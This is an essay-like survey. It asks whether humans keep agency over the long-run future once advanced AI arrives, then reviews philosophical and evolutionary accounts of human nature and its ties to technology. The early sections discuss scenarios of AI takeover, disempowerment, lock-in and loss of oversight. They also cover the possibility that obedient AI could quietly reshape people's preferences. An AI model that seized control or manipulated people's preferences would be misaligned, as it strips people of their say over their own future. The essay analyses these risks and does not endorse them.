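# Human Agency over the Long-Run Future after Advanced AI, and the Definition of Human Nature

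## What the two questions ask

Human agency over the long-run future is the ability of humans, alone or together, to choose among long-run futures and have the choice take effect. "Long-run" means at least thousands of years, and some writers mean millions or trillions. Human nature is the ways of thinking, feeling and acting that people have just by being human. Philosophers have argued about it since classical Greece and China, and they still disagree about whether it exists.

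The question about agency is whether humans can still shape where civilization goes if advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems come to do most of the work and make most of the decisions. The question about human nature is what the phrase means, and whether anyone can define it without reference to technology, in the broad sense that includes stone flakes, fire and writing as well as computers. The second question bears on the first because the people of the far future may have altered themselves a great deal, or handed over control to beings they made. Whether humans still choose would then depend on who counts as human and what counts as choosing.

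Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) use the term for AI advanced enough that, for any human, someone could build a system that matches or beats that person at every task and costs no more. The cost condition matters because a machine that does a lawyer's job for ten times the lawyer's fee leaves the lawyer employed. They mean roughly human-level ability, not superintelligence, and they think AI well below human level in some areas might be enough for their purposes, so a working definition can say "nearly all tasks" instead of "every task".

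On the current state of AI, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, preprint, July 2026) cites AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) that accidentally shut down Amazon's cloud service while working on its code, and a chip company that badly overestimated what an AI coding tool could do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, preprint, October 2026) does not assume that anyone will build AGI, and notes that many catastrophe scenarios depend on capabilities that no system has yet demonstrated.

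### Four senses of human agency

People use "human agency" and "human control" to mean four different things: a person's ability to run their own life, the ability of a group such as a firm or a parliament to decide things together, the ability of humanity as a whole to steer its long-run path, and humans' ability to make AI systems do what they are told and stop when told to. Writers on this topic often switch from one meaning to another within an argument.

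Chin and colleagues offer a definition of control that helps to separate the two questions. They define it as the ability to set goals and achieve them, subject to some conditions. The goals must be plausibly attainable, so someone who aims to travel faster than light is not in control. They must not be a foregone conclusion, so humanity does not control the sunrise. Success must also be reliable, so winning the lottery does not count as control. On this definition, "are humans in control?" has no answer until somebody specifies which humans and at what level, because an individual, a coordinated group and the species can each have control while the others lack it.

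The philosopher Bales gives an example in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* where the senses diverge. Suppose humans keep most of Earth's resources and live freely and well, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilization across it. People on Earth choose their work and friends, and their parliaments function, but they have almost no say in what that civilization does. Bales would call this disenfranchisement, a loss of influence over civilization's shape, without incapacitation, the loss of the power to build a good life. (His remaining category, domination, is AI having illegitimate power over people.) He grants that some would refuse to call this disempowerment because humanity can still maintain a flourishing society, and he leaves the question somewhat open because the word implies a judgement about how bad the situation is. The label hardly matters for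 long-run agency, since these people have agency over Earth but none over the rest of the galaxy.

Bales counts humanity as having influence over civilization so long as some process centred on humans steers it, and he includes the dictatorial whims of a single human. So the species could also keep its long-run agency while all but one of its members lost theirs. Anyone who hopes that "humans" will decide the future probably means more than that, and should make that clear.

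Discussion of AI risk focuses mostly on control of AI systems, which is neither the same as long-run human agency nor enough to secure it. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an AI system could do exactly what people intend and still reduce their agency. The easiest way for a system to satisfy people's preferences may be to change them, and those people may still feel that they are the ones deciding. Whether real systems do this is an empirical question, but the possibility shows that people could lose agency to a system that obeys them.

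Chin and colleagues think humanity might keep control of what it cares about, such as its food supply, without directly controlling AI systems. They also point out that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts. The second point is sound. The first, as they more or less concede, fails against an AI that could completely undermine human oversight, because no amount of care over human institutions would help.

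### Little influence and lost influence

Humans do not have much long-run agency now. *On the emergence of history's reins* illustrates this with the people of the 1870s, who presumably did not hope to give their great-great-grandchildren nuclear weapons, social media and climate change. These came from arms races, markets, the spread of ideas, and institutions that people once chose and could not easily change afterwards. Factory farming, for example, exists because many individuals wanted meat and markets combined their demand, yet a lot of people find the resulting system repugnant.

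The essay gives three reasons why human agency over the long-run future is weak: people understand little about long-run effects, mostly care about nearer ones, and coordinate badly. It treats all three as partial barriers. People framed the US constitution, worked to abolish slavery and founded the United Nations, and some of these efforts achieved much of what people intended but also had consequences nobody foresaw.

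This baseline supports the deflationary reply that humanity cannot lose control it never had. But weak influence can grow, and a permanent loss rules that out. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring it, and they stress that it could happen to a humanity that survives and prospers. Handing decisions to AI does not by itself meet this definition, because people who delegate may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. It depends on whether they could in practice take the decisions back. Chin and colleagues similarly treat a loss of control as ordinary if there is a way to recover from it, as when people miss trains or governments lose elections.

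Finnveden and colleagues define a related term, lock-in. A feature of the future is locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. Human extinction is an example. They reject the definition in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, on which key aspects of civilization become almost impossible to change, because it requires deciding which beings have which options, and that is hard to settle for beings designed to dislike certain changes. They admit that their own definition has the drawback of covering both a rash decision that fixes one person's guess about the good society and the settled view of a society that has thought for a very long time and remains open to argument. Lock-in can therefore be either a loss of agency or the result of using it successfully.

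### What long-run agency requires

Human agency over the long-run future first requires that more than one such future be within reach. People can make choices all the time and still have only one long-run future open to them. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one where competition between actors pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

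Mitelut and colleagues hold that an effective agent must be able to predict the outcomes of its actions as well as change the world. They worry that people surrounded by far more intelligent systems would lose the ability to predict outcomes, even if they could still change the world. A person who presses buttons without knowing what they do has some power, but is not choosing among futures.

Power and coordination go together at this scale, since no one can steer a civilization without commanding the cooperation of other people or of machines. *On the emergence of history's reins* calls the point at which some agent or coalition has enough power, foresight and coordination to decide which new forces shape the world the "Choice Transition". A liberal democracy with a well-enough informed electorate would qualify, since the definition requires neither omnipotence nor a single ruler.

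The essay adds that the people steering must care about long-term consequences. Strictly, caring is a condition for using long-run agency, not for having it, just as someone who stays home on election day still has the right to vote. The distinction matters little in practice, because few people will build the institutions for a purpose that hardly anyone cares about.

Finally, Chin and colleagues require that whoever is in control can revise goals as well as set them, and that a working loop connects sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. This is hard to achieve over a thousand years because the people who make a choice will (on present lifespans) die long before its main effects arrive. Somebody else has to notice if it has gone wrong and have the authority to change it. If a founding generation's choices could never be changed, that generation would have had long-run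 agency, but later generations would have none.

### Five claims about the long-run future

How much room there is for any of this depends on what sort of future is on the way. Finnveden and colleagues set out five possible claims:

- Humanity will almost certainly go extinct within a million years.
- Darwinian pressures will spread intelligent life through the stars and quickly push it toward maximal reproductive fitness.
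- Moral reflection will reliably bring intelligent life to some particular higher goal, such as making all creatures as happy as possible.
- Nobody will ever be in a position to predict what intelligent beings will choose to do over the next thousand years.
- Many features of society could hold steady for millions or trillions of years, in many different forms, and early events will settle which form.

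Humans would have no say over the far future under either extinction or Darwinian drift. Before extinction, though, they could still make decisions for a long time, perhaps a million years, which is about two hundred times as long as people have had writing.

Moral convergence is harder to classify. Intelligent beings reach the higher goal by thinking, and they presumably endorse it when they get there, so in one sense they choose it. But they would have reached it anyway, much as someone who correctly adds a column of figures does their own reasoning without influencing the answer. People disagree about whether this is enough agency. Someone who wants the future to go well may be delighted with convergence, but it will not please those who want the future to be up to us.

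If the future were permanently unpredictable, humans would have little long-run agency, because nobody could aim at a result a thousand years away and expect to get it. Each generation may still have freedom in its own time.

The remaining possibility is that early choices become permanent, a claim Finnveden and colleagues defend for a world with AGI. It leaves the most room for human choice but distributes it very unevenly. The people in power when those choices are made have a great deal, and their descendants have whatever those people leave open. They might leave a lot open, for example by creating an institution that resists every source of change except democratic voting or moral reflection. An early war or accident, rather than a choice, could also settle which form becomes permanent.

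Their defence concerns what AGI would make feasible, not what is likely to happen. They think permanent unpredictability is unlikely, but they allow that one could reasonably argue that the long run will probably end in extinction, Darwinian drift or moral convergence. A reader can therefore accept all their claims about feasibility and still conclude that the long run is not open to human choice.

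### Why the meaning of "human" matters

Only the claim about extinction mentions humanity. The others concern intelligent life or society, and intelligent life might not be human. Even if a claim allows for plenty of choice, those choices may be made by a successor, meaning any being that takes over from present humans, such as a genetically altered descendant, an AI, or a brain emulation (a software copy of a particular person's brain).

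Sienicki and Sienicki define human extinction as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*. By that definition, humanity would be extinct and have no agency in a future where the last biological humans have died, even if billions of brain emulations remember human childhoods, argue about human politics and vote on what to do with the solar system. If humanity is instead defined by memory, character or values, it would be flourishing in that future, with more long-run agency than ever. Both descriptions fit the same facts, so no forecast about AI could settle which to use. Answering the question about agency therefore requires answering the one about human nature. Accounts of human nature disagree even about whether it is an essence that makes each of us human, a set of typical traits, a cause of those traits or a moral standard.

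Blended agents, described in *On the emergence of history's reins*, are a less exotic case. They take some of their agency from humans and some from AI systems. Some look like people with better tools. Others, such as a government in which AI does the planning and humans make some of the judgements, may be a new kind of decision-maker.

A definition of human nature can include the use of technology or leave it out. If making and relying on tools is part of what humans are, a person who thinks with the help of AI is doing something humans have always done. If human nature can be separated from tools, we can at least look for a line between a person whom AI helps and a person whom AI has replaced. Neither answer alone settles whether humans are still making the decisions. One can grant that humans are tool-users by nature and still deny that a human is deciding when the tool makes every decision.

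The evidence on these questions comes in very different kinds. Conceptual argument can separate the senses of a word, but it cannot forecast. The evolutionary record bears on whether there were ever humans without technology. Theoretical arguments and formal models establish what follows from their assumptions, which may be false. History offers cases of deliberate influence that lasted and cases of influence that did not, all from a world without AGI. Observations and experiments with present AI systems cover only those systems and the people who use them, so any broader conclusion is extrapolation. Surveys show what people believe about human nature or the future, but not whether those beliefs are true. With all of this evidence, as Sienicki and Sienicki warn, support for one step in a chain of events is not support for the whole chain.

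## Philosophical accounts of human nature

Philosophers disagree about human nature partly because they want to define it for different purposes, such as determining who is human or guiding how to live, and partly because some want one definition to serve every purpose.

Speaking a language is a good trait for testing the definitions. Nearly every adult does it and, as far as anyone knows, no other animal does, but some people never speak. Many of them are deaf and use a sign language instead. Others never acquire any language, because of a severe disability or, very rarely, because nobody talked to them as children.

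### Human nature as a form to grow into

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* traces the structure of the debate to Aristotle and separates several ideas that later readers conflated under his name. The most minimal, which he shared with Plato, contrasts nature with technē, the products of skill and intention. Human nature is then what remains after we subtract culture and upbringing, so it excludes technology by definition. Aristotle's fuller idea is that a natural thing, such as an acorn, contains the source of its own development. "Nature" can mean either that source or the mature form it tends towards, and for humans the mature form is also the one they ought to reach.

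Later tradition added that human nature is an essence, a property that every human must have and that makes them human. Most scholars now think Aristotle did not hold this view. He refused to define animals by a single difference, and the traits he used to distinguish humans include speech, blinking, upright posture and fleshy buttocks. He also could not have used deliberation as a test of who is human, since he counted slaves as human but claimed they lacked the capacity for it.

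Aristotle's main argument for the moral part is that if a kind of thing has a characteristic function, a good one performs it well, as a good eye sees well. He holds that the function of a human being is to exercise reason, or to live by it, so a good human life must centrally involve reason. But while an eye has a function in the body that uses it to see, it is not obvious that a whole person has one. Evolutionary biology does not support the claim, because it does not single out one mature form as the goal of development and treat other outcomes as the result of interference. By contrast, on Aristotle's view, an adult who never speaks is human but has fallen short of the form.

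Philippa Foot, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), and Michael Thompson, in *Life and Action* (2008), try to keep the form of Aristotle's account without the rest of his picture of nature. Thompson starts from the sentences in field guides and wildlife films, such as "the domestic cat has four legs". A three-legged cat does not refute this sentence, so the sentence cannot be about all cats. Thompson argues that it is not about most cats either, since such a sentence can be true of a life form even when few individuals fit it. On his account, an individual that lacks what its life form has is defective in that respect. Foot holds that moral judgement is literally the same kind of evaluation, so a bad person is a defective human in much the way a sickly plant is a defective plant.

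One argument for this view is that we can hardly describe a living thing without such sentences. Gardeners rely on them whenever they judge a plant's health. Thompson adds that we already presuppose the idea of the human life form when we understand ourselves as breathing, eating or feeling pain, so we do not get it from biology. If he is right, no discovery about evolution could refute the view.

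But people also talk easily about the essences of races and genders, which is no evidence that those essences exist. Thompson's sentences may describe how people think about animals rather than how animals are. Being an unusual specimen also does not by itself give a person a reason to change. Someone could accept that humans typically keep promises, admit to being a poor example of the species, and still ask why that should matter.

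Speech illustrates both problems. "Humans speak a language" is as good a field-guide sentence as the one about cats, but by that standard a deaf woman who signs, works and raises a family is defective. If we replaced it with "humans use a language", she would no longer count as defective, but a person who never acquires any language still would. We seem to prefer the second sentence because her life is going well, which is an ethical judgement and not an observation about the species.

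Martha Nussbaum accepts this openly. She bases her list of central human capacities on ethical reflection about which lives are fully human, and does not claim to derive it from biology. Even so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one critic objects that setting a species norm disrespects the right of deaf communities to set standards for their own lives. It is also unclear what the concept of human nature adds if the ethics has to come first.

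In a line of thought prominent in Kant, what matters about humans is their ability to step back from their desires and ask whether those desires give them reasons to act. Anything else with that ability belongs to the same kind, whatever its species, so angels, aliens and artificial agents could belong, while some humans would not. Speech would matter only as a sign of reasoning or an aid to it. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who reads Aristotle's function argument in this way, thinks the ability changes what it is to live a life at all. The view is coherent as an account of persons but odd as an account of human nature, since being human would be neither necessary nor sufficient for having human nature.

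### Hull's objection from evolution

The philosopher of biology David Hull argued in *On Human Nature* (1986) that there is probably no such thing. His target was the essence. The argument, as Machery (2008), in *A Plea for Human Nature*, and Ramsey (2013), in *Human Nature in a Post-Essentialist World*, reconstruct it, goes roughly like this:

1. An essence would do for humans what the number of protons does for a chemical element. Any atom with eight protons is oxygen, wherever it came from.
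2. A species is a lineage, a stretch of one branch on the tree of life. An organism belongs to it through descent, however much or little it resembles the others.
3. Members of a lineage vary. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes keep producing differences, and evolution needs those differences to work on. So nothing guarantees that all humans share any particular trait.
4. Nothing guarantees that a shared trait is unique to humans either. Related species inherit many of the same genes, and separate lineages can evolve the same trait independently.
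5. If some trait were universal and unique for a while, that would be a temporary accident. It would still not be what made anyone human.
6. Humans therefore have no essence. If human nature has to be an essence, there is no human nature.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about lineages. Samuels (2012), in *Science and Human Nature*, imagines an atom-for-atom duplicate of President Obama on a distant planet, who shares no ancestors with anyone on Earth. The duplicate would be human if an inner essence made us human, but not if descent is what counts, even though nobody could tell him from Obama by examining them. Hull did allow that a synthetic organism could belong to the species if it had offspring with ordinary humans.

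Philosophers often proposed language as the human essence. Descartes claimed in 1637 that even the dullest person can arrange words to give a sensible answer to whatever someone says, and that no animal or machine could. But some people never acquire language, so the trait is not universal, and nobody seriously concludes that they belong to another species. Language also looks less unique to humans now that chatbots give apt answers to most of what people type, whether or not they understand it.

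Hull anticipated the fallback view that an animal is human if it has enough of some cluster of traits, with no single trait required. He answered that biologists had already tried to sort organisms into species purely by similarity, and had found indefinitely many ways to do it. He also suspected a moral motive behind the search for an essence, and asked why we must all be essentially the same to have human rights. His question is fair, because a person who cannot speak has as strong a claim to be free from torture as one who can, and defenders of human rights can say so without a theory of human nature.

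The argument succeeds against an essence made of inner traits, but its last step depends on whether its "if" clause is true. One reply keeps the word "essence" but defines it historically, so that being human means having the right ancestors. This definition distinguishes humans from other animals but explains nothing about what humans are like. Every animal that reproduces sexually has parents of its own species, so having such parents cannot explain why only humans hold parliamentary debates.

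### Replies that do without an essence

Machery instead defines human nature as the set of properties that humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species, and he does not use it to determine who is human. Human nature in this sense includes walking on two legs and flinching at a sudden noise, even though many other animals also flinch. The traits need not be useful, since some may be by-products of evolution or may have spread by chance. Human nature also includes the capacity to speak, even though it develops only in people exposed to language and some people never have it. Those people are just as human, and Machery insists that there is nothing wrong with lacking a trait that is part of human nature.

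Hull's argument does not apply to this account, because the account doesn't require traits to be universal or unique to humans. It is also close to what evolutionary psychologists mean by human nature. The account still has some content, since to say that bias against outsiders is part of human nature is to deny that people have it solely because their society taught it to them.

Machery considers the objection that his definition excludes nothing. For example, people believe that water is wet, and they could not have come to believe it without an evolved sense of touch. He replies that evolution contributes to this belief without explaining it. Human shame probably has an evolutionary explanation, as a modified version of an emotion that the common ancestors of humans and great apes had. People instead learn that water is wet from contact with water, and this belief is not a modified version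 of any earlier trait.

Ramsey thinks that defining human nature as what most humans have leaves out too much. It excludes menopause, for example, because only women go through it. Machery accepts such exclusions on the practical ground that social scientists already study differences and neglect similarities. This is a reason to study similarities, but not much of a reason to reserve the phrase "human nature" for them.

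Ramsey also objects that Machery cannot separate evolved traits from learned ones, because no trait is due exclusively to social learning. This is not quite fair, since Machery grants that learning can help a trait develop and asks only whether the trait has an evolutionary history. But that history may itself include social learning. People have long changed the surroundings in which their children learn, and those surroundings have affected which children thrived. The capacity for speech, for example, may well have evolved alongside the practice of speaking to infants. If so, it is hard to say where the evolutionary explanation stops and the social one starts.

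It is also unclear which humans the generalizations cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an estimate of 150,000 years for the age of the species, and notes that symbol use and complex toolmaking are often thought to have become fully established only about 50,000 years ago. Many psychological traits that are common today may therefore have been absent from most humans for two thirds of the species' history. Machery responds by tying human nature to a particular time. He suggests that dark skin stopped being part of human nature when human skin colour became varied, perhaps 7,000 years ago. This view is consistent, but it makes human nature much less permanent than the phrase usually implies.

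A list of typical traits also doesn't explain why people have them. Samuels therefore identifies human nature with the mechanisms that produce human psychology, including the growth of the nervous system in the embryo, visual processing, memory, and ways of learning that depend on help from other people. He claims that these mechanisms explain typical human traits, not that they define who is human, so some humans may lack them. His account fits the work of linguists and psychologists, who want to know how children learn a language.

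On Samuels's account, the mechanisms for learning language are part of human nature, and speaking is an effect of it. A child whom nobody talks to may have all of those mechanisms and never speak, while a child with a severe disorder may lack some of them. Judged by Machery's list, both children lack the same trait. Samuels can say how they differ, which seems to me, and presumably to most psychologists, worth knowing.

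Samuels's account has trouble with variation among humans. He describes the humans who may lack a causal essence as deviant, abnormal or borderline, and Hull would ask what makes one human abnormal if evolution favours no particular version of the species. Samuels could safely answer that "abnormal" just means unusual, but his account would then depend on statistics again. Mechanisms can also vary with upbringing. Samuels mentions the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. How strongly a person sees it depends a good deal on the environment they grew up in, though many people assume that everyone's visual system produces it.

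Stotz and Griffiths (2018), in *A Developmental Systems Account of Human Nature*, identify human nature with the whole process of human development, including the environments that people make for their children. This process explains differences as well as similarities, such as why one child speaks, another signs and another does neither, without treating any of the three as the natural outcome. The drawback is that human nature then includes nearly everything that affects how humans turn out, and it can differ radically from one period to another.

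Ramsey's own definition starts from all the ways a person with a particular set of genes could live. Across those possible lives, some traits tend to follow others. For instance, speaking fluent English always comes after exposure to English. This pattern is not trivial, since the same exposure doesn't lead a dog to speak English. Ramsey calls the overall pattern of traits across a person's possible lives their individual nature, and defines human nature as the corresponding pattern across all the possible lives of existing humans.

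He measures each link between an earlier trait A and a later trait C with two quantities:

- Pervasiveness, p = P(A), is the proportion of lives that contain A.
- Robustness, r = P(C given A), is the proportion of lives containing A that go on to contain C.

There is usually a trade-off between how common a condition is and how reliably it leads to a given outcome. Drinking alcohol is common but seldom leads to cancer of the oesophagus. Heavy drinking combined with smoking is less common but leads to it more often. At the extreme, the condition is a complete description of one life up to some moment, so the outcome always follows, but the condition applies to almost nobody. Links that are both common and reliable are the central parts of human nature, and the others are more marginal.

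The question "is it natural to do C?" then becomes "is C natural for those who have A?" It is natural for hearing children who grow up among speakers to speak, and for children who never encounter a language not to speak. Both patterns are part of human nature. On this point the account improves on Machery's, which treats people who never speak as exceptions to a rule.

An obvious worry about Ramsey's account is that it counts any reliable pattern in human lives as part of human nature. His later book, *Human Nature*, addresses the objection that this makes the account so permissive as to be vacuous. He answers that his critics still treat human nature as a set that each trait either belongs to or does not, whereas his account describes how traits are associated with one another. I think this answers the charge of vacuity, but not the related objection that a full list of such patterns would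 not itself explain anything, even if it contained many explanations.

Counting possible lives also means that a new invention need not change human nature, because it may only lead people into lives that were already possible for them. However, all the evidence comes from lives people have actually led. Ramsey reasonably says that controlled experiments let scientists project beyond the cases they have seen, but such experiments are a poor guide to lives in a world unlike any that has existed.

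### Whether to keep the term

In *Human Nature: The Very Idea* (2012), Tim Lewens doubts that the concept of human nature is as useful as people want it to be. Descent determines who is human but explains little else, and the facts that do explain human behaviour are not what makes anyone human. Lewens also warns that we are prone to see purposes and essences in species, so readers may still take "human nature" to imply them even when a writer carefully defines it otherwise. He could describe speech just as well without the phrase, by saying that most people talk, how they learn to, and why some do not.

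Lewens concludes that human nature cannot guide decisions about enhancing people. Ramsey (2012), in *How human nature can inform human enhancement*, accepts his criticisms of Machery but rejects this conclusion, arguing that the patterns in human lives bear on what an enhancement would do. They surely do, but so does any other fact about consequences, and calling these patterns "human nature" gives them no extra authority. The dispute is narrower than it looks, since Lewens has no reason to deny that the patterns exist and Ramsey does not claim that they show what is good.

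Maria Kronfeldner's *What's Left of Human Nature?* (2018) divides the concept of human nature into three. The first concerns membership in the species, which genealogy determines. The second describes what humans are typically like, and the third covers what explains those typical traits. Each concept refers to something real and different. Speech, for example, is a typical trait and belongs under the second, while the resources that allow children to acquire it belong under the third. Because speech has no bearing on species membership, a person who never speaks is still fully human, though atypical in one respect.

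Kronfeldner's motive is partly moral. *Recent Work on Human Nature* (2014), an earlier survey she wrote with Neil Roughley and Georg Toepfer, mentions the complaint that talk of human nature has served to mark groups as deficient or sub-human. A writer can do that by describing what is typical and then treating it as a requirement for counting as human, and Kronfeldner's division makes this switch easy to notice. It is less clear that one phrase should keep covering three different things, and she considers giving up the phrase.

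### Marx and Sartre

Marx and Sartre both reject a fixed human nature, but for different reasons from Hull's. In his notes on the philosopher Feuerbach (1845), Marx wrote that the human essence is in reality the ensemble of social relations, not an abstraction inherent in each individual. On his view, what people want and can do depends on how their society produces what it needs, so a theory that treats commercial competition as the core of human nature is probably only describing a commercial society. Marx and Engels thought that language also arises from people's need to deal with one another. On this view, a child who never learned to speak because nobody talked to them has missed a social relation and has no inner flaw.

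Social relations must have something to shape, and creatures that felt no hunger or could not learn would have been shaped differently. Marx more or less agreed, since in *Capital* he distinguished human nature in general from human nature as each historical period modifies it. He is best read as denying that most of what people call human nature is permanent. How much belongs to human nature in general is a question for historians and biologists.

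Sartre denied that there is a human nature. A craftsman who makes a paper-knife first has an idea of what it is for, and Sartre thought that people who believed in a human nature were imagining God as this kind of craftsman. Without God, he argued, nobody planned humans before they existed, so they exist first and define themselves afterwards by what they do. For Sartre, whether a person can speak is a fact about their situation, and being human consists in having to decide what to make of such facts.

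Humans can have traits in common without having been designed. Evolution has no plan, yet it gave nearly all humans two kidneys. Sartre could reply that a shared condition is not a nature, because it does not determine what anyone should become. That seems right, but it makes his point a moral one that does not contradict Machery's list. Sartre also appears to attribute one deep feature, freedom, to every human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly places him with the Renaissance philosopher Pico della Mirandola among those who treat free will as what distinguishes humans.

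### How the accounts compare

| Account | Allows variation? | Explains behaviour? | Supports moral conclusions? | Lets human nature change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An essence (Hull's target) | Not in the essential trait | Sometimes meant to | Only with further argument | Only if those who change stop being human |
| Aristotle | Yes, as falling short of the mature form | Yes, by an inner tendency | Yes | No |
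| Foot and Thompson | Yes, often as defects | Mostly describes | Yes | Possibly, over millennia |
| Kant and Korsgaard | Yes, in all but the capacity for reason | Yes, through people's reasons | Yes | No |
| Machery | Yes, but minority traits fall outside | Partly, through evolution | No | Yes |
| Samuels | Yes | Yes, through mechanisms | Sets the matter aside | Yes, if the mechanisms change |
| Stotz and Griffiths | Yes, differences are part of it | Yes, through development | Not by itself | Yes, even radically |
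| Ramsey | Yes, differences are part of it | Each link may, the list does not | Not directly | Yes |
| Lewens | Yes | Leaves this to particular sciences | No | Doubts that the question is useful |
| Kronfeldner | Yes | Only in the explanatory sense | Not from what is typical | Yes |
| Marx | Yes, between societies | Yes, through social relations | Disputed | Yes, for the most part |
| Sartre | Yes | No, choices do that | No fixed standard | Nothing fixed to change |

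Accounts of human nature support moral conclusions most directly when they include a normative standard in the definition. A list of what most people do implies nothing about how they should live without a further premise about what is good. Conceptual argument can establish this much, and it can also show that a person who never speaks may be human on every account that defines being human by descent.

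Anyone who predicts that AI will change human nature, or that it never could, has to say how they define human nature before the prediction can be checked. Suppose that children come to learn to talk mainly from machines, and that they talk rather differently as a result. For Stotz and Griffiths, human nature would have changed, because the machines would now be among the things that make people what they are. For Machery, it would not have changed unless the species had evolved. They could disagree about this while agreeing on every fact about the children. Philosophy cannot pick out one correct definition, because biologists classifying fossils and parents wondering what their children need are asking different questions. Nor can it establish which traits people share, what causes them, or how long they will last.

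## Evidence on whether human nature can be separated from technology

Archaeologists, geneticists and neuroscientists know a good deal about what caused the traits humans share, and tools were among the causes. People disagree about whether that makes technology part of human nature.

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama separates human nature from technology. He defines human nature as the behaviour and characteristics that are typical of the human species and arise from genes rather than environment. On his view, people in very different societies feel much the same emotions because they have nearly the same genes. Ploughs and telephones are part of the environment, so they change how people live without changing what people are. He worries about biotechnology because it could alter the genes themselves. He also raises an objection to his own view,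 which is that evolution has been changing the human lineage for millions of years, so perhaps humans have no fixed characteristics except a general ability to modify themselves.

Several philosophers hold that humans are technical by nature. In *Man* (1940), Arnold Gehlen called humans deficient beings because they have no fur, claws or fangs and few reliable instincts. He argued that they survive only by remaking their surroundings, using tools in place of the organs they lack. Helmuth Plessner, writing in 1928, based his argument on self-awareness instead. He held that humans, unlike other animals, can look at themselves from outside, so they have to decide how to live, and they need made things such as clothes and tools to do it. He called this natural artificiality.

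Bernard Stiegler, in *Technics and Time* (1994), rejected the idea that humans were already complete before they invented tools. A flaked stone outlasts its maker and others can learn the technique from it, so humans inherit part of what they are through objects as well as genes. Andy Clark's *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003) is about individual minds. When someone does long multiplication on paper, the paper holds steps that the person doesn't have to remember. Clark concludes that the pen and paper are part of the thinking, and that human brains are unusually good at using tools this way.

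Fossils can test Gehlen's biology and Stiegler's history, and brain scans bear on Clark's view of the mind. Plessner's argument rests on what self-awareness involves, so no fossil could refute it. An obvious problem with Gehlen's version is that a defenceless animal that needed tools to survive would have died out before inventing them. More likely, its ancestors were already using tools for some of what teeth had done while their teeth shrank.

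### Stone tools older than *Homo*

The oldest known flaked stone tools come from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya and are about 3.3 million years old. No known fossil of *Homo*, the genus of living humans and their closest extinct relatives, is that old. *Subspheroids in the lithic assemblage of Barranco León (Spain)* dates the earliest to 2.8 million years ago, and *What the eastern African stone tool evidence tells us* dates the first appearance of the genus to about 2.3 million years ago. According to *Nut Cracking Tools Used by Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, the only members of the human lineage known from the time of Lomekwi had brains no bigger than those of living African apes.

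Archaeologists date such tools by dating the sediment around them. At Namorotukunan, also in Kenya, they used a reversal of the Earth's magnetic field recorded in the rock. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* reports tools from 2.75 million years ago, found 2.3 metres below the level of the reversal, and others from 2.44 million years ago, found about two metres above it.

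The method works only if the tools come from the dated layer. Manuel Domínguez-Rodrigo and Luis Alcalá argued in 2016 that the evidence for this at Lomekwi was too weak. Without Lomekwi, the gap between tools and *Homo* could be small. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, dates the next oldest site, Nyayanga, to about 2.9 million years ago. The teeth found with the tools there belong to *Paranthropus*, a side branch of the human family, but this does not prove that *Paranthropus* made the tools. Key also estimates from the spacing of known sites that stone flaking began about 3.89 million years ago, but admits that the figure is more precise than the evidence allows.

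This evidence fits Stiegler's history quite well, since tool-making probably began before our ancestors were fully human. But upright walking, also a human trait, is older than any known flaked tool. Upright walkers left footprints at Laetoli in Tanzania 3.66 million years ago. They may have carried sticks or naturally sharp stones, which archaeologists would have little hope of identifying.

The hand is a better candidate for a trait that tools shaped. In experiments that Key reviews, people with stronger grips and longer fingers used stone flakes more efficiently, so natural selection could have favoured such hands. Large hand-axes appear about 1.75 million years ago, and a hand bone from 1.42 million years ago has a projection that stabilizes the hand under heavy loads. Either the projection came first and made hand-axes practical, or the use of hand-axes favoured people who had it. Key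 says that settling the order requires better evidence.

### Fire and the cooking hypothesis

Richard Wrangham argues in *Catching Fire* (2009) that cooking turned an ape-like ancestor into *Homo erectus*, the first species with roughly modern body proportions. Cooked food is softer and yields more energy, so an animal that cooks can manage with smaller teeth and a smaller gut and can feed a larger brain, all of which *Homo erectus* had. Wrangham adds that people today fare badly on an entirely raw diet, which suggests their bodies have adapted to cooking.

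The dates are a problem for Wrangham's cooking hypothesis. Key puts the reduction in gut size at about 2.0 to 1.8 million years ago, possible use of fire at 1.5 to 1.0 million, and convincing evidence of cooking at only about 780,000 years ago. Wrangham can correctly reply that a small campfire rarely leaves traces that last a million years, but the hypothesis then rests mainly on the anatomy it is supposed to explain.

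Stone tools, rather than cooking, may explain the small teeth. Katherine Zink and Daniel Lieberman showed that cutting or pounding food with stone tools before eating it greatly reduces the work of chewing, and people were doing this long before the earliest clear evidence of cooking. Either way, the cause would be technology. But tools alone can't explain the change, since *Paranthropus* seems to have made them and kept its huge teeth. Nobody has ancient DNA from these populations, and Key describes several of the proposed links between culture and anatomy as conjecture.

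### Dairying and lactase persistence

The clearest case of a technology changing human genes is much more recent. The enzyme lactase splits lactose, the sugar in milk, into two smaller sugars that the gut can absorb. Most mammals, including most humans, make far less lactase after infancy. Adults who keep making it have lactase persistence. The main European form comes from a single-letter DNA change near the lactase gene, and one copy is enough. Other changes with the same effect arose separately among African and Middle Eastern herders.

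People without lactase persistence can still use milk. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* explains that yogurt and cheese contain less lactose than fresh milk, and that most adults without the trait can drink modest amounts of fresh milk.

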